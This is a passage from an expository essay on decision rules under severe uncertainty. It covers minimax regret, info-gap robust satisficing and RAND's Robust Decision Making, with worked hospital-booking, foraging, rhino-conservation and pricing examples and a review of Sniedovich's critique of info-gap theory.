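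The charge is weaker against a rule that uses a narrower set of priors. Suppose the hospital's probability of a surge ranges from 0.02 to 0.20, and a forecast that is right 95 percent of the time in every season predicts no surge. Updating each prior by Bayes' rule lowers the top of the range to about 0.013, so the hospital switches from B to A under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, but stays with C under Wald's maximin.

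### What minimax regret does with data

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls maximin "intentionally ultra-conservative" and favors minimax regret for medical decisions. In common settings with data from a randomized trial, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the higher average outcome in the trial.

Minimax regret is appealing partly because it takes the size of mistakes into account. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) explains that in a choice between two treatments, regret is the probability of choosing the worse one times the loss from doing so. A 5 percent chance of missing a drug that cures 40 more patients per hundred has a regret of 2 cures per hundred, while a 40 percent chance of missing a drug that cures one more has a regret of only 0.4. Standard significance tests limit the probability of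 one kind of mistake regardless of its size. Across a wide range of sample sizes and trial designs, choosing the treatment that did better in the trial had a much lower maximum regret than using these tests.

When data only narrow the possibilities, minimax regret often divides people between the options. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives a formula for the division. Suppose an old drug cures between 50 and 60 percent of patients and a new one between 40 and 90 percent. Maximin gives everyone the old drug because its lower bound is higher. But the cure rate could then be as much as 40 percentage points lower than with the new drug. If everyone got the new drug instead, the cure rate could be as much as 20 points lower than with the old one. Minimax regret gives the new drug to 40/(40 + 20), or two thirds, of the patients, which limits the regret to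 13.3 points whichever drug is better.

Minimax regret may not give a unique recommendation. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that infinitely many rules minimize the greatest regret if the data leave enough doubt about the policy's effect. In an example with numbers from an earlier empirical study and an estimated effect of 20 in the most similar country, one of these rules gives the policy to everyone and another to about 92 percent. They suggest preferring the rule that randomizes least.

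Minimax regret can also leave evidence unused. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) discusses Parmigiani's claim that minimax regret has the same flaw as maximin. In a mild case from the booking example, a forecast reveals with certainty whether a season of rebookings is coming but doesn't distinguish a quiet season from a surge, and the lowest achievable maximum regret stays at 29.4. Montiel Olea and colleagues think the problem is more serious for maximin in realistic decisions, and the results from medical trials seem to support them.

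Minimax regret can also lead a hospital to abandon its own plan once the forecast arrives. Suppose the hospital doesn't randomize and must plan its response to the 95 percent accurate surge forecast in advance. The plan with the lowest maximum expected regret, 19.5, is to use A if the forecast predicts no surge and C if it predicts one. But if the forecast then predicts no surge and the hospital reapplies the rule to the three seasons, it switches to B, because A still has a possible regret of 245.

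Lim and Park trace this conflict to the absence of a prior. If every state could have produced the data, then updating the set of all possible priors gives back the same set, and the decision-maker has learned nothing. They propose criteria that avoid the conflict, but the decision-maker has to supply a probability distribution over the data she expects to see. Someone who can commit to a plan before seeing the data doesn't face this problem.

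### Options nobody chooses

Minimax regret compares each plan with the best available one, so a new plan can change the ranking of the old ones. Suppose a manager proposes plan D, which cancels most routine appointments to make room for urgent cases. It scores 10 in a quiet season, 20 with many rebookings and 80 in a surge. The best score in a surge rises from 45 to 80, and the greatest regrets become:

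| Plan | Without D | With D |
|---|---|---|
| A, aggressive | 245 | 280 |
| B, moderate | 30 | 60 |
| C, current practice | 50 | 50 |
| N, do nothing | 100 | 100 |
| D, urgent cases first | – | 90 |

The hospital now prefers C to B, although neither option has changed and it does not intend to use D. If it can randomize, it goes from choosing B 98 percent of the time to choosing C two thirds of the time. Maximin still picks C, since D's worst score is 10.

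Savage credits this objection, now usually called menu dependence, to the statistician Herman Chernoff. He compares the rule to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore takes a duck instead of a chicken. He replies that nobody claims the rule finds the best act, and that it is useful where people's probabilities are too vague for them to say what "best" means. He adds that the reversal looks natural in a group, since a committee about to agree on chicken might compromise on duck once somebody mentions goose.

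This reply is reasonable for a committee, but less reassuring if someone with a stake in the result chooses the options on the menu. A manager who wants C can get it by proposing D. Fixing the menu in advance would prevent this, but that is hard to do for an agent that invents its own plans.

### Doing well by several criteria

A decision-maker may not have to pick one rule and accept its faults. In *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024) study a seller who must set a price, possibly at random, without knowing how much buyers are willing to pay. They consider three goals: the highest worst-case revenue, the smallest worst-case regret, and the highest worst-case ratio of revenue to what a fully informed seller would earn.

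A pricing rule's score on each goal is a percentage showing how close it comes to the best achievable result. For instance, a score of 80 percent on regret means the rule's worst-case regret is at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the smallest possible. The table gives each rule's lowest score on any goal, over a grid of cases in which the seller knows the highest possible valuation and one other fact.

| Pricing rule | Seller knows the mean | Seller knows mean and variance | Seller knows the median | Seller knows the lowest valuation |
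|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for revenue | 58% | 51% | 34% | 33% |
| Best for regret | 44% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Best for ratio | 68% | 71% | 41% | 31% |
| Combined | 92% | 86% | 61% | 58% |

To find the combined rule, Anunrojwong and colleagues pick a percentage, use a linear program to check whether any pricing rule reaches it on all three goals, and search for the highest percentage that works. The gain over the specialized rules is large in every column. But when only the lowest valuation is known, a rule that reaches 58 percent can still have a worst-case regret up to 1.7 times the smallest possible.

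The same idea works on the booking system. Tossing a coin between B and C gives a worst expected value of 32.5, which is 72 percent of maximin's 45. Its greatest expected regret is 40, for a score of 29.4/40, or 74 percent. B alone scores 44 percent on worst value, and C alone scores 59 percent on regret. These results weaken the case for using only maximin or only minimax regret, though they cover just two problems, and a combined rule is still menu-dependent because of its regret part.

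### Learning with imprecise beliefs

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) shows that an agent that evaluates its options by their worst case can still learn. It starts from the problem that no realistic list of exact models contains the true environment. A household robot, for instance, may be able to assign fixed probabilities to how objects move. For people, it may only know a set of probability distributions that their behavior stays within, and they may change that behavior in response to the robot.

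Each hypothesis M in their framework therefore maps each action a to an "imprecise belief", a closed convex set M(a) of distributions over what the agent will observe. In every round, the environment may use any distribution in the set, even one chosen to harm the agent. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, and only one of them needs to contain the environment's behavior.

An action's value under M is its expected reward in the worst case, and the best such value over all actions is

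v(M) = max over a of min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[r],

where r is the reward. Appel and Kosoy define regret over T rounds as T × v(M) minus the expected total reward, in the worst environment that fits M. This differs from Savage's regret, which compares a choice with the best one for the actual state. They avoid comparing with the best action in hindsight, because in some problems of this kind the regret on that measure grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

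The algorithm keeps an estimate of each action's outcome. In each round, it chooses a probability distribution over actions that keeps the expected shortfall small under every hypothesis close to the estimate. If the shortfall is large under some other hypothesis, the action's result will help distinguish that hypothesis from the estimate. The algorithm then drops hypotheses that have disagreed too much with its estimates.

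The estimates come from a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis bets against market predictions that conflict with it, and an additional bettor profits when predicted rewards are too high. The algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays constant. Since no bettor can keep winning forever, the predictions can't stay badly wrong or too optimistic for long.

For tasks split into episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the regret after T episodes is at most proportional to H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many episodes, the bound on average regret per episode falls to about a tenth. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). The new algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one could achieve a similar bound.

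If the environment is not hostile, the agent benefits, because its average reward approaches or exceeds the highest v(M) among the hypotheses that fit the environment. This is a good answer to the objection that worst-case reasoning ignores evidence, since the agent assumes the worst case only within each hypothesis and learns which hypotheses to trust.

These bounds all assume that the agent knows the reward function and can calculate its reward from its actions and observations. If a booking system learned this way and its reward were the number of patients seen, it would get better at keeping that number high in difficult seasons, regardless of what the number leaves out.

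## Info-gap robust satisficing and how it is computed

Info-gap theory starts from a best estimate, rather than from a list of what could happen as maximin and minimax regret do. It also uses a critical level, which is the lowest outcome the decision-maker counts as acceptable, and ranks actions by how wrong the estimate could be before the outcome drops below that level. The estimate can be of almost anything, including a utility function, so the method can deal directly with a doubtful objective.

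Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory from his work on the reliability of mechanical structures, according to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*. The theory belongs to a tradition going back to the economist Herbert Simon, who used "satisficing" to mean seeking a result that is good enough instead of the best one.

### Building the robustness function

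Ben-Haim (2000), in *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty*, starts with a nominal estimate of the uncertain quantity v. The analyst then builds a family of sets U(α) around this estimate, one for each α ≥ 0. U(0) contains only the estimate, and the sets are nested, so each one includes all those with smaller α. α is called the horizon of uncertainty, and the analyst doesn't claim to know its true value.

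Let R(a, v) be the reward from action a if the true value is v, and let c be the critical level. The robustness of action a is the largest horizon at which every member of the set still meets the critical level:

α̂(a, c) = max { α : min over v in U(α) of R(a, v) ≥ c }.

Robustness is zero if the action falls short of c even when the estimate is right. The robust-satisficing rule picks the action with the greatest robustness. (Long, Sim and Zhou (2022) develop a related rule for the case where the uncertain quantity is a probability distribution.)

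An example in Ben-Haim (2011), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, concerns an animal looking for food. Suppose it has one hour left before nightfall. Its present patch yields 1 unit of energy an hour for certain. Its best estimate for another patch is 1.1, with an error of about 0.1, so U(α) contains every yield from 1.1 − 0.1α to 1.1 + 0.1α. If the animal stays for t hours and then moves, its worst total at horizon α is t + (1 − t)(1.1 − 0.1α). Setting this equal to c and solving for α gives

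α̂(t, c) = (1.1 − 0.1t − c) / (0.1(1 − t)).

If the animal needs 0.9 units to survive the night, moving after 0.1 hours has a robustness of 2.1 and moving after 0.4 hours has 2.7, so it should move later. If it needs 1.03 units, the robustness values are 0.67 and 0.5, so it should move earlier.

Errors can also be favorable. For a windfall level w, which is higher than the decision-maker expects to reach, the opportuneness function gives the smallest horizon at which w becomes possible:

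β̂(a, w) = min { α : max over v in U(α) of R(a, v) ≥ w }.

Low values are better here because a small surprise would be enough. For a windfall of 1.2 units, the animal's estimate has to be wrong by 1.2 error units if it moves early and by 2.3 if it moves late. An animal that needs 0.9 units therefore gives up some opportuneness by choosing the more robust option. Ben-Haim finds that robustness and opportuneness usually conflict in this way, but not always.

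### Trade-offs and crossing curves

An action's robustness never increases as the critical level rises, because if the action guarantees a high reward across a set of possible errors, it also guarantees any lower reward across that set. Robustness reaches zero when the critical level equals the action's estimated reward, as long as even a small error could lower the reward. An agent that maximizes estimated reward therefore has no margin of error for getting the reward it expects.

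The decision-maker can look at the whole curve before choosing a critical level. Lowering the level slightly gains a lot of robustness where the curve is steep, and raising it loses little robustness where the curve is flat.

The robustness curves of two actions may cross. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, considers options with an estimated value m and an error scale σ, where U(α) contains every value within ασ of the estimate. The robustness of such an option at critical level c is (m − c)/σ. Plans X and Y from the discussion of the optimizer's curse had estimates of 70 and 65 and errors of 20 and 5, so their robustness is (70 − c)/20 and (65 − c)/5. The curves cross at a critical level of about 63.3. X is more robust above that level and Y below it.

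Smith and Winkler's adjustment also favored Y, but it needed a prior for plans of this kind. Robust satisficing reaches the same choice without a prior, provided the hospital can accept a value below 63.3. Two people who agree on every estimate and every uncertainty set can still choose differently because they need different minimum values. A slight change in this critical level can also switch the choice between very different policies.

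### The booking system

In the booking system, the utility function is the uncertain quantity, so the three columns of its table again stand for rival objectives. The nominal estimate is U1, the objective the designers wrote down. Let U(α) be the set of all mixtures of U1, U2 and U3 in which U2 and U3 have a combined weight of at most α.

The largest possible α is 1, where the weight on U1 may be zero. Info-gap sets normally have no outer limit, but Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, accepts a limit that follows from the definition of the uncertain quantity. For example, a probability can't exceed 1. The same reasoning applies to a mixing weight.

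A plan's score under a mixture is a weighted average of its scores in the three columns. Plans A, B and C all score lowest under U3, so the worst mixture at horizon α gives the whole weight α to U3. The worst scores are

A: 100 − 300α, B: 70 − 50α, C: 50 − 5α,

while doing nothing always scores 0. Setting each score equal to c gives a robustness of (100 − c)/300 for A, (70 − c)/50 for B and (50 − c)/5 for C, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

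| Critical level | A, aggressive | B, moderate | C, current practice | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 64 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 | A and B tie |
| 60 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0 | B |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0 | B |
| 47.8 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.44 | B and C tie |
| 45 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 1 | C |
| 20 | 0.27 | 1 | 1 | B and C tie |

Plan A is the most robust for critical levels between 64 and 100, B between about 48 and 64, and C between 20 and about 48. B and C tie at 20 and below, and doing nothing ties with them at 0. The opportuneness function doesn't help choose between the plans, because no plan scores higher under U2 or U3 than under U1.

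The choice of plan therefore depends on the critical level, and a demanding level leads to the most dangerous plan. A hospital that insists on a score of 80 gets plan A, even though A's score could fall to −200 and is no longer guaranteed to reach 80 once U3 has a weight of 7 percent. The rule protects the hospital only if someone sets a modest level. One natural level is 50, the score of current practice under U1, which selects plan B. But a hospital that would accept 45 would get plan C, which reaches that level under all three objectives. It seems hard to defend 50 over 45 with much confidence.

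The result also depends on the common scale. If a point under U3 were worth half as much as a point under U1, the scores in the last column would be −100, 10 and 22.5. The curves would then cross at about 57 and 33 instead of 64 and 48, and a hospital with a critical level of 45 would switch from C to B.

The sets expand only toward U2 and U3, so even a robustness of 1 offers no protection if all three objectives leave out something the hospital wants, such as access for patients without smartphones. The analysis also privileges U1 by centering the sets on it, which is part of what critics mean when they call info-gap theory local. They also object that it is maximin in another form.

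Doubt about the utility function need not change the choice. Ben-Haim considers a person who must choose between two lotteries and knows the probabilities but is unsure of her utilities for the prizes. She requires the expected utility of the lottery she picks to exceed the other's by at least k, and her uncertainty sets are ellipsoids centered on her estimated utilities. If the first lottery has an estimated advantage of Δ, the robustness of choosing it is (Δ − k)/ξ and that of choosing the second is (−Δ − k)/ξ, where ξ measures how strongly errors in the utilities affect the comparison. Since ξ is the same for both, she always picks the lottery with the higher estimated expected utility.

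In that case, robust satisficing gives no protection against a wrong utility function, because it never departs from what the estimate recommends. It makes a difference in the booking example because the critical level applies to each plan's own score and moving away from U1 lowers A's score far more than B's or C's. The designers have to know something about which plans are most exposed to errors in the objective, and build that knowledge into the sets.

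### When greater robustness means a greater chance of success

Robustness is not a probability, so a robustness of 0.40 for plan B doesn't mean that B has a 40 percent chance of scoring 50. But under some conditions, the more robust of two actions is also at least as likely to meet the critical level. Ben-Haim calls results of this kind proxy theorems. They would let someone maximize the probability of success without knowing any probabilities.

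One version, in Ben-Haim, compares two actions whose robustness is positive and finite. Both rewards must depend on a single uncertain number q and move in the same direction when q rises. The sets must grow without jumps, and neither the sets nor the probability distribution of q may depend on the agent's action.

To see why this works, suppose a higher q is worse. Each action meets the critical level up to some cutoff and fails beyond it. The more robust action has the higher cutoff, so it succeeds at every q where the other one does, and no probability distribution can make the other one more likely to succeed.

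The theorem applies to plans A and B. Moving all the weight from U1 to U2 lowers A's value by 60 points and B's by 10, and moving it to U3 lowers them by 300 and 50. For any mixture, each plan's loss is proportional to the sum of the weight on U2 and five times the weight on U3, so this sum can serve as q. At a critical level of 60, B is therefore at least as likely as A to succeed, whatever the probabilities of the different mixtures. If exactly one of the three objectives is true, with the prior weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 used earlier, B has a 98 percent chance of success and A has 90 percent. A still has the higher expected value under those weights. The two criteria can disagree because the probability of success doesn't depend on how far a plan's value lands above or below the critical level.

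Plans B and C can't be reduced to a single number in this way, because C loses nothing under U2. At a critical level of 48, B has a robustness of 0.44 and C has a robustness of 0.40. But if the true objective has weights of 0.15 on U1, 0.50 on U2 and 0.35 on U3, B falls short of the critical level with a score of 47.5, while C reaches it with 48.25. If objectives like this one are likely enough, C is more likely than B to reach the critical level, even though B is more robust.

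Ben-Haim argues that the single-number condition is less strict than it looks, because several uncertainties can often be combined into one. In his monetary policy example, a central bank wants to keep inflation below a ceiling but doesn't know how quickly the public's expectations of inflation and output will adjust. Both unknowns affect later inflation through one combined term that doesn't depend on the interest rate, so the theorem applies. But it is of very little use to the bank, because in this model a higher rate always lowers inflation. Raising the rate therefore improves both robustness and the probability of success, and the bank would have no reason to stop unless it had some further goal.

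Another version of the theorem allows the distribution to depend on the action. It requires that the distributions for different actions become identical once shifted and rescaled, as normal distributions do, and that the sets U(α) are shifted and scaled in the same way. At a critical level of 60, plan X has a robustness of 0.5 and plan Y has a robustness of 1. If the plans' true values are normally distributed around their estimates, with the stated errors as standard deviations, X has a 69 percent chance of success and Y has an 84 percent chance.

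The optimizer's curse can make the more robust plan less likely to reach the critical level. Under the prior that Smith and Winkler's adjustment used for these plans, the true values of X and Y center on 54 and 62, not on the raw estimates of 70 and 65. At a critical level of 64, X has a robustness of 0.3 and Y has 0.2, but X has a 13 percent chance of reaching that level, compared with 33 percent for Y. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because sets centered on the raw estimates don't meet its conditions.

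It can also fail when the goal has limits on both sides. In *Info-Gap Economics*, Ben-Haim explains that a policy change that makes overshooting less likely tends to make undershooting more likely. Suppose a policy has to land within 10 points of its target. One policy has an expected miss of 0 and an error of 10, so its robustness is 10/10 = 1. Another has an expected miss of 5.5 and an error of 5, so its robustness is 4.5/5 = 0.9. If the errors are normally distributed, the first succeeds 68 percent of the time and the second 81 percent.

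Ben-Haim's most general version gives a necessary and sufficient condition when the reward depends on a single number. This condition, which he calls coherence, roughly means that a change of action affects the sets and the true distribution in compatible ways. He accepts that it may not hold in practice, and suggests that agents can find suitable sets by trial and error, since those who do will survive more often. This seems plausible for animals that look for food every day, but it is much less reassuring for a designer who has to choose an objective once and can't risk a serious failure.

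### Saving the Sumatran rhino

Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005), in *Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation management*, apply the method to a real dispute over how to save the endangered Sumatran rhino. In 1987, an earlier team compared the options by expected utility and ranked captive breeding best. Conservationists tried it, but it failed to increase the population, and capturing wild rhinos substantially harmed at least some groups.

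Regan and colleagues use a simplified version of the problem, with numbers that they chose for illustration. The utility of an option is the probability that the population survives for 30 years, which depends on what is causing the decline. ("Demographic accidents" are chance events, such as a run of deaths, that can wipe out a small population.)

| Cause of decline | Captive breeding | New reserve | Translocation | Probability of this cause |
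|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic accidents | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Loss of habitat | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Poaching | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Disease | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected utility | 0.195 | 0.14 | 0.095 | |

At horizon α, every probability and utility may differ from its estimate by up to a fraction α of that estimate, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. In the worst case, all the utilities fall by that fraction, and demographic accidents, the cause under which every option does worst, become more likely. The worst-case expected utility is (1 − α)(0.195 − 0.185α) for captive breeding and (1 − α)(0.14 − 0.05α) for a new reserve. The reserve loses less as α grows because its results vary less from one cause to another.

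The robustness curves for captive breeding and the reserve cross at a critical level of about 0.071, where both options tolerate errors of 41 percent. At a critical level of 0.12, captive breeding tolerates errors of 22 percent and the reserve only 11 percent. At 0.05, the reserve tolerates errors of 55 percent and captive breeding 51 percent. Translocation is not the most robust option at any critical level above zero, and no option has any robustness above 0.195.

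With these numbers, robust satisficing would have changed the recommendation only for managers willing to accept a survival chance of about 7 percent or less. The example therefore gives little reason to think the method would have prevented the mistake, although its figures are invented and can't settle the question. Regan and colleagues also list other possible reasons for the failure. For example, the analysis may have left out a cause of decline or treated causes as separate when several were acting at once. Widening the intervals around the numbers in the table doesn't protect against either error.

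The method allows for errors in the utilities, which here are predictions of whether the rhinos will survive. The managers might be wrong about how well a reserve works, but the analysis assumes that survival is what they want. Putting a wider interval around each utility is much easier than deciding how far, and in which direction, a hospital's count of patients seen might differ from what its designers care about.

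## The dispute over info-gap and over satisficing as a norm

Ben-Haim's books describe info-gap theory as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has argued since 2006 that info-gap is a special case of Wald's maximin and is unsuitable for the severe uncertainty Ben-Haim designed it for. The dispute involves a broader question of whether it is rational to seek a good-enough outcome across many circumstances, which philosophers have discussed mostly in connection with a planning method from RAND.

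### Info-gap as an instance of maximin

Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, starts from a general form of Wald's rule,

max over d in D of min over s in S(d) of f(d, s).

The decision-maker picks d, Nature picks the worst state s from a set S(d) that may depend on d, and the payoff is f(d, s). Sniedovich lets the decision be a pair (a, α) of an action and a horizon of uncertainty. Nature picks the uncertain quantity v from the set U(α). The payoff is α if the action's reward R(a, v) reaches the critical level c, and 0 otherwise.

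Info-gap's rule is an instance of maximin in which the decision-maker chooses an action together with a value of α. The worst-case payoff is α if the action meets the critical level throughout U(α), and 0 otherwise. For a given action, the highest worst-case payoff is therefore the largest α at which the action never fails, which is the action's robustness. Choosing the action that maximizes this payoff gives the robust-satisficing choice.

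Suppose the critical level in the booking system is 60. Plan B's worst score at horizon α is 70 − 50α, so the pair (B, 0.2) guarantees a payoff of 0.2, but the pair (B, 0.3) guarantees nothing because B could then score 55. Plan A's best pair has an α of 0.13, and plan C never reaches 60. Maximin over pairs therefore picks B, as robust satisficing does.

In an FAQ on info-gap theory, Ben-Haim (2010) replies that maximin and robust satisficing aren't identical, because they don't always make the same choice. Suppose the hospital believes that U2 and U3 could have a combined weight of up to 0.5, and it needs a score of 55. Maximin, applied directly to the scores, picks C, because C's worst score is 47.5, compared with 45 for B and −50 for A. But C can't reach 55 under any mixture. B scores at least 55 up to a horizon of 0.3, and A only up to 0.15, so robust satisficing picks B.

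This reply is compatible with the theorem because the two sides are discussing different maximin problems. The payoff is the size of a set in Sniedovich's problem and the plan's score in Ben-Haim's. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, compares maximin to the concept of a passenger car and info-gap to a two-seater convertible. In this analogy, info-gap can differ from other maximin models and still be a maximin model.

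The theorem refutes the claim that info-gap is radically different from earlier theories. It is a weaker criticism of info-gap's recommendations, because the general form of maximin is flexible enough to include even expected utility maximization, if f(d, s) is the expected utility of d and doesn't vary with s.

Ben-Haim accepts that a modeler can always describe one rule's choices with the other. The table shows how this works for the booking system.

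| Rule applied to the scores | Input | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Horizon of 0.5 | C |
| Robust satisficing | Critical level of 47.5 | C |
| Maximin | Horizon of 0.3 | B |
| Robust satisficing | Critical level of 55 | B |

An economist who sees the hospital choose B can explain the choice with either rule by assuming a suitable horizon or critical level. The hospital doesn't have this freedom. If it thinks the horizon is 0.5, it can't adopt 0.3 just to make the guaranteed score acceptable. If it has no idea of the horizon, it can't apply maximin to the scores, but it may still know what score it needs.

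Sniedovich objects that info-gap cannot represent maximin problems in general, and he challenges its supporters to translate two harder problems whose constraints must hold in every state. His objection limits how far the equivalence extends, but it doesn't affect simple cases like the booking system. In that case, the practical difference is whether the hospital finds it easier to defend a horizon or a critical level.

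### The locality objection

Sniedovich's other objection would matter even if info-gap were entirely new. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Ben-Haim offers info-gap theory for severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be a wild guess, the range of possible values is vast, and nobody can say which values are more likely.
2. An action's robustness depends only on how it performs close enough to the estimate to be inside, or just outside, the largest set in which it never fails.
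3. Under severe uncertainty, there is no reason to expect the truth to lie close to the estimate.
4. Greater robustness is therefore no reason to expect an action to succeed.

Sniedovich proves the second step as a theorem. The greatest robustness that any action achieves doesn't depend on the size of the whole range of possibilities, provided the range extends slightly beyond the set corresponding to that robustness. For example, plan B has a robustness of 0.20 at a critical level of 60. If a fourth objective became possible at horizons above 0.5, and B scored −10,000 under it, B's robustness would still be 0.20 and the hospital would still pick it.

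Sniedovich's main example is an investor who splits one unit of money between two securities and needs a final value of at least 10. The estimated values per unit invested are 16 and 14, and the uncertainty sets are circles around that point. The most robust choice puts 60 percent in the first security and tolerates errors up to a distance of 7.2. If the estimates were 20 and 20, the most robust choice would be an even split, which tolerates errors up to 14.1. As the estimates move from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, the recommended share in the first security rises from 0 to 100 percent. Sniedovich asks why the investor should prefer 60 percent to 50 if all these estimates are guesses.

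An investor who maximized the estimated value would be even more exposed to a bad guess. She would put everything in whichever security had the higher estimate, and would move all of it if the order changed. The info-gap recommendation changes more gradually with the estimate than the rule it is supposed to replace, but that is only a modest advantage if the estimate is a wild guess.

Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, equates info-gap robustness with the "radius of stability", an established measure of how far conditions can move from a nominal point before a system becomes unstable. He considers this local measure appropriate for small disturbances but argues that looking only around an estimate isn't enough when uncertainty is severe. If the estimate were good enough to justify doing so, he reasons, the uncertainty wouldn't be severe.

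Ben-Haim replies that an info-gap model isn't local because its sets usually expand without limit. He adds that nobody needs to know the true horizon, and that there is usually no worst case. This doesn't answer the theorem, because the calculation of robustness stops at the first failure even if the sets grow forever. Sniedovich also points out that an unbounded range can have a worst case, as with the sine function, which never falls below −1.

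Ben-Haim (2012), *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, gives a better reply. The more robust an action is, the wider the range around the estimate over which confidence in it is justified. How local the conclusion is therefore depends on the robustness calculated. At a critical level of 45, for example, plan C has a robustness of 1, so it is acceptable under every mixture of the three objectives.

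This works well when some option is acceptable almost everywhere. In other cases, someone has to judge whether a robustness of 0.20 is large, which requires some idea of how wrong the estimate could be. Ben-Haim accepts that the analyst must judge this. The hospital can therefore rank its plans without knowing the horizon, but it can't tell how much to trust the top-ranked plan.

### Two outside assessments

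Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, review how ecologists have used info-gap. They are concerned that the method is sensitive to the initial estimate, that its analysis is local, that users set up the model of errors arbitrarily, and that users apply ideas about plausibility ad hoc. They advise ecologists not to use it by default.

The robustness ranking of plans X and Y from the discussion of the optimizer's curse depends on how the analyst models errors. Their estimates were 70 and 65, with errors of 20 and 5. At a critical level of 50, X has a robustness of 20/20 = 1 and Y has 15/5 = 3, so Y comes first. If the analyst instead measures errors as a fraction of each estimate, X has 20/70 = 0.29 and Y has 15/65 = 0.23, so X comes first. An analyst who knows that Y's estimate is four times as precise has good reason to use the first scale,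 but one facing severe uncertainty may have no basis for either.

Hayes and colleagues also find that ecologists used the method almost entirely for uncertain parameters. They mostly ignored uncertainty about the model's structure and about how its parameters depend on each other, which can be just as severe. This criticism applies more to the users than to the theory, since Ben-Haim allows the uncertain quantity to be a function or a set of functions. But it is much easier to put an interval around a number than to build a sensible family of sets around a model's structure.

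The philosopher Jan Sprenger takes a more favorable view in a 2011 draft, quoted in Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). Sprenger likes that scientists can start from their best model and avoid complicated averaging over many models, but he also sees this as a weakness, because the model may be badly biased. He warns that the robustness function can mislead when a system is strongly nonlinear. In an earlier abstract, he argues that local approaches are often the only ones available, and that a reference scenario can help people understand a system even when the scenario is highly uncertain.

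Sprenger's position seems reasonable for a scientist with one tolerable model and no credible way to describe the alternatives. It gives her a reason to do a local analysis, but not to call the result protection against severe uncertainty.

### The case for a good-enough outcome

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, defend robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice. They think that most decisions involve some ambiguity, where nobody can specify meaningful probabilities, and that trying to maximize utility may then be self-deceptive. In their view, a person should instead ask what outcome would be good enough and choose the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances.

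Ben-Haim adds that many people who claim to maximize are really trying to meet a requirement. Stockbrokers may advertise that they maximize their clients' wealth, but at the end of the year they boast of having beaten other brokers. A broker who needs only to beat the competition has no reason to take extra risks for the highest possible return.

His simplest argument concerns a choice between a familiar option with a known result and an innovation that looks better but is much more uncertain. If the familiar option meets the requirement, keeping it guarantees success. Otherwise, keeping it is certain to fail, so switching can't lower the chance of success. The decision-maker can therefore always tell which option is at least as likely to succeed without knowing any probabilities.

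This argument assumes that all failures are equally bad, so with a requirement of 80 the hospital would again choose plan A. Current practice would miss that target by 30 points, but A could miss it by 280. Robust satisficing is most convincing where there is a real threshold, such as the energy an animal needs to survive the night.

### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making around 2000. Analysts using it run a computer model repeatedly to see how each policy performs in many possible futures. They look for policies that do reasonably well in most of those futures, and for the conditions under which each policy fails.

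Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, illustrate the method with Robalino and Lempert's (2000) study of climate policy, which compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. The study's model simulated many different energy users, whose decisions affected the economy and later decisions.

Some inputs were well known, such as the preindustrial concentration of carbon dioxide, while others were known only to within a range. There were too many combinations to examine them all, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 to represent the rest. The analysts identified the five parameters that mattered most to the decision, varied these across the selected futures, and held the others at their average values. They measured the regret of each policy in each future.

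The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if energy users had varied preferences and the new technologies became either more productive at larger scale or better understood as people adopted them. Robalino and Lempert also mapped how the choice depended on the probability of severe climate damage and the probability that the economy departed from standard assumptions in these ways. The combined policy did better when both probabilities were moderate or large. The last step was to search the full range of combinations for counterexamples, which could lead to new policies and another round of analysis.

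This method largely avoids the locality objection because it examines futures across the whole plausible range. Analysts still have to decide which futures are plausible and how to compare policies that do well in different groups of futures.

Lempert and colleagues sometimes present the method only as a way to frame decisions and reveal trade-offs, but they also recommend robustness and satisficing as criteria for choosing under deep uncertainty. In a 2003 book, they define a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures, as assessed by different measures of value. Mogensen and Thorstad examine this recommendation but set aside the use of different measures of value.

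### Hidden probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad think the main appeal of robustness is that it avoids relying on a best guess. A policy that maximizes expected utility under one probability distribution may be terrible under others that the evidence also allows. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule ranks policies only by their expected utility under the most pessimistic distribution, so two policies that do equally badly under that distribution rank equally, even if one does far better under most of the others.

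There are infinitely many distributions, so referring to "most" of them requires a way to measure the size of a set of distributions. Starr's domain criterion, which Lempert cites as an inspiration, specifies this measure explicitly. It gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities to the states and picks the act with the highest expected value under the largest share of them.

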